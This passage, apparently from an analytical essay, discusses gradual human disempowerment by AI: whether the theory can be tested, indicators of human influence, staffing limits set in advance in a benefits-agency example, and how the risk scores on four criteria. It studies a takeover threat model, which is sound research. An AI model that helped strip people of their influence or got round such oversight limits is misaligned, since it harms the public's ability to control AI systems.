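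Parts of the argument are testable, however. If governments respond to citizens because they need them, they should gradually become less responsive as more of their revenue comes from AI companies and less from wages. Researchers could compare countries or regions as their revenue shifts. If wages fell sharply as a share of income in several democracies and voters still got what they asked for about as often as before, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

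Another objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so even Kasirzadeh's perfect storm might not be permanent. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her example shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that people could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

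### Indicators and limits set in advance

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, but human influence has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide directly, and a tonne has the same effect whoever emits it. A hospital that lets AI schedule its cleaners and a government that lets AI choose military targets have each delegated one decision, but the two differ too much in importance to be added together.

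Several partial measures are possible. Boudreaux's suggestion of tracking how often people override AI recommendations is one, and Kulveit and colleagues propose others.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Shares of output that go to workers and to AI; major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI without supervision | Workers' share can fall for other reasons, and companies may not report who really decided |
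| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships between people and AI | People and AI often produce content together |
| Politics | Complexity of laws; use of AI in courts, policymaking and security; how well elections and consultations still change outcomes | Laws were complicated long before AI, and security agencies keep secrets |

Christiano's argument also applies to these indicators. If a regulator rewards companies for having a person approve every decision, companies will hire people who approve everything. An indicator is harder to fake if it measures what people can still do. The benefits agency, for example, could switch its system off for a week every year and count how many claims the remaining staff decided correctly. If the result fell, managers would learn that staff were losing these skills before the agency had to rely on them.

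The agency could use the same reasoning to set a minimum staff size. Since a staff can at most triple in a year, the agency needs at least 67 caseworkers to get back to 200 within one year, which is as long as borrowed staff could cover the work. A rule against going below 67 would have stopped the fourth cut, from 80 to 40. The agency would then have saved 133 salaries by the end instead of 190, or 30 percent fewer. A finance minister may decide that this is too much to pay to guard against a danger that has not appeared, but she would be making that choice deliberately.

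Kulveit and colleagues propose broader limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human participation in important work. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt one alone may lose power to those that don't. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

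The proposals also differ on timing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work would have to come late in the chain of events leading to harm, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met. *Disempowerment spirals* recommends dealing with problems while they are small, because the point of no return comes well before the worst harm. Income support would help displaced workers but would not restore their influence, so it can't replace earlier limits on AI.

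### Gradual loss of influence on the four criteria

The evidence for a gradual AI catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for climate change or the effects of nuclear weapons. Most of the AI evidence concerns early steps that people can still reverse, and the later stages in the table are predictions.

| Criterion | Early steps | Later stages, if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Very many, each small and usually sensible; limits set in advance could add clearer ones | Few that matter, because people cannot enforce their decisions |
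| Visibility | Partial; researchers can measure some skills and habits, but have no common measure of influence | Poor, since people would rely on AI to judge the situation and might be growing richer |
| Time for adaptation | Possibly decades, but nobody knows where the threshold lies | None after the threshold, which people may pass long before the worst harm |
| Reversibility | High for one organization that keeps its staff and skills; lower where competitors continue | Very low or none |
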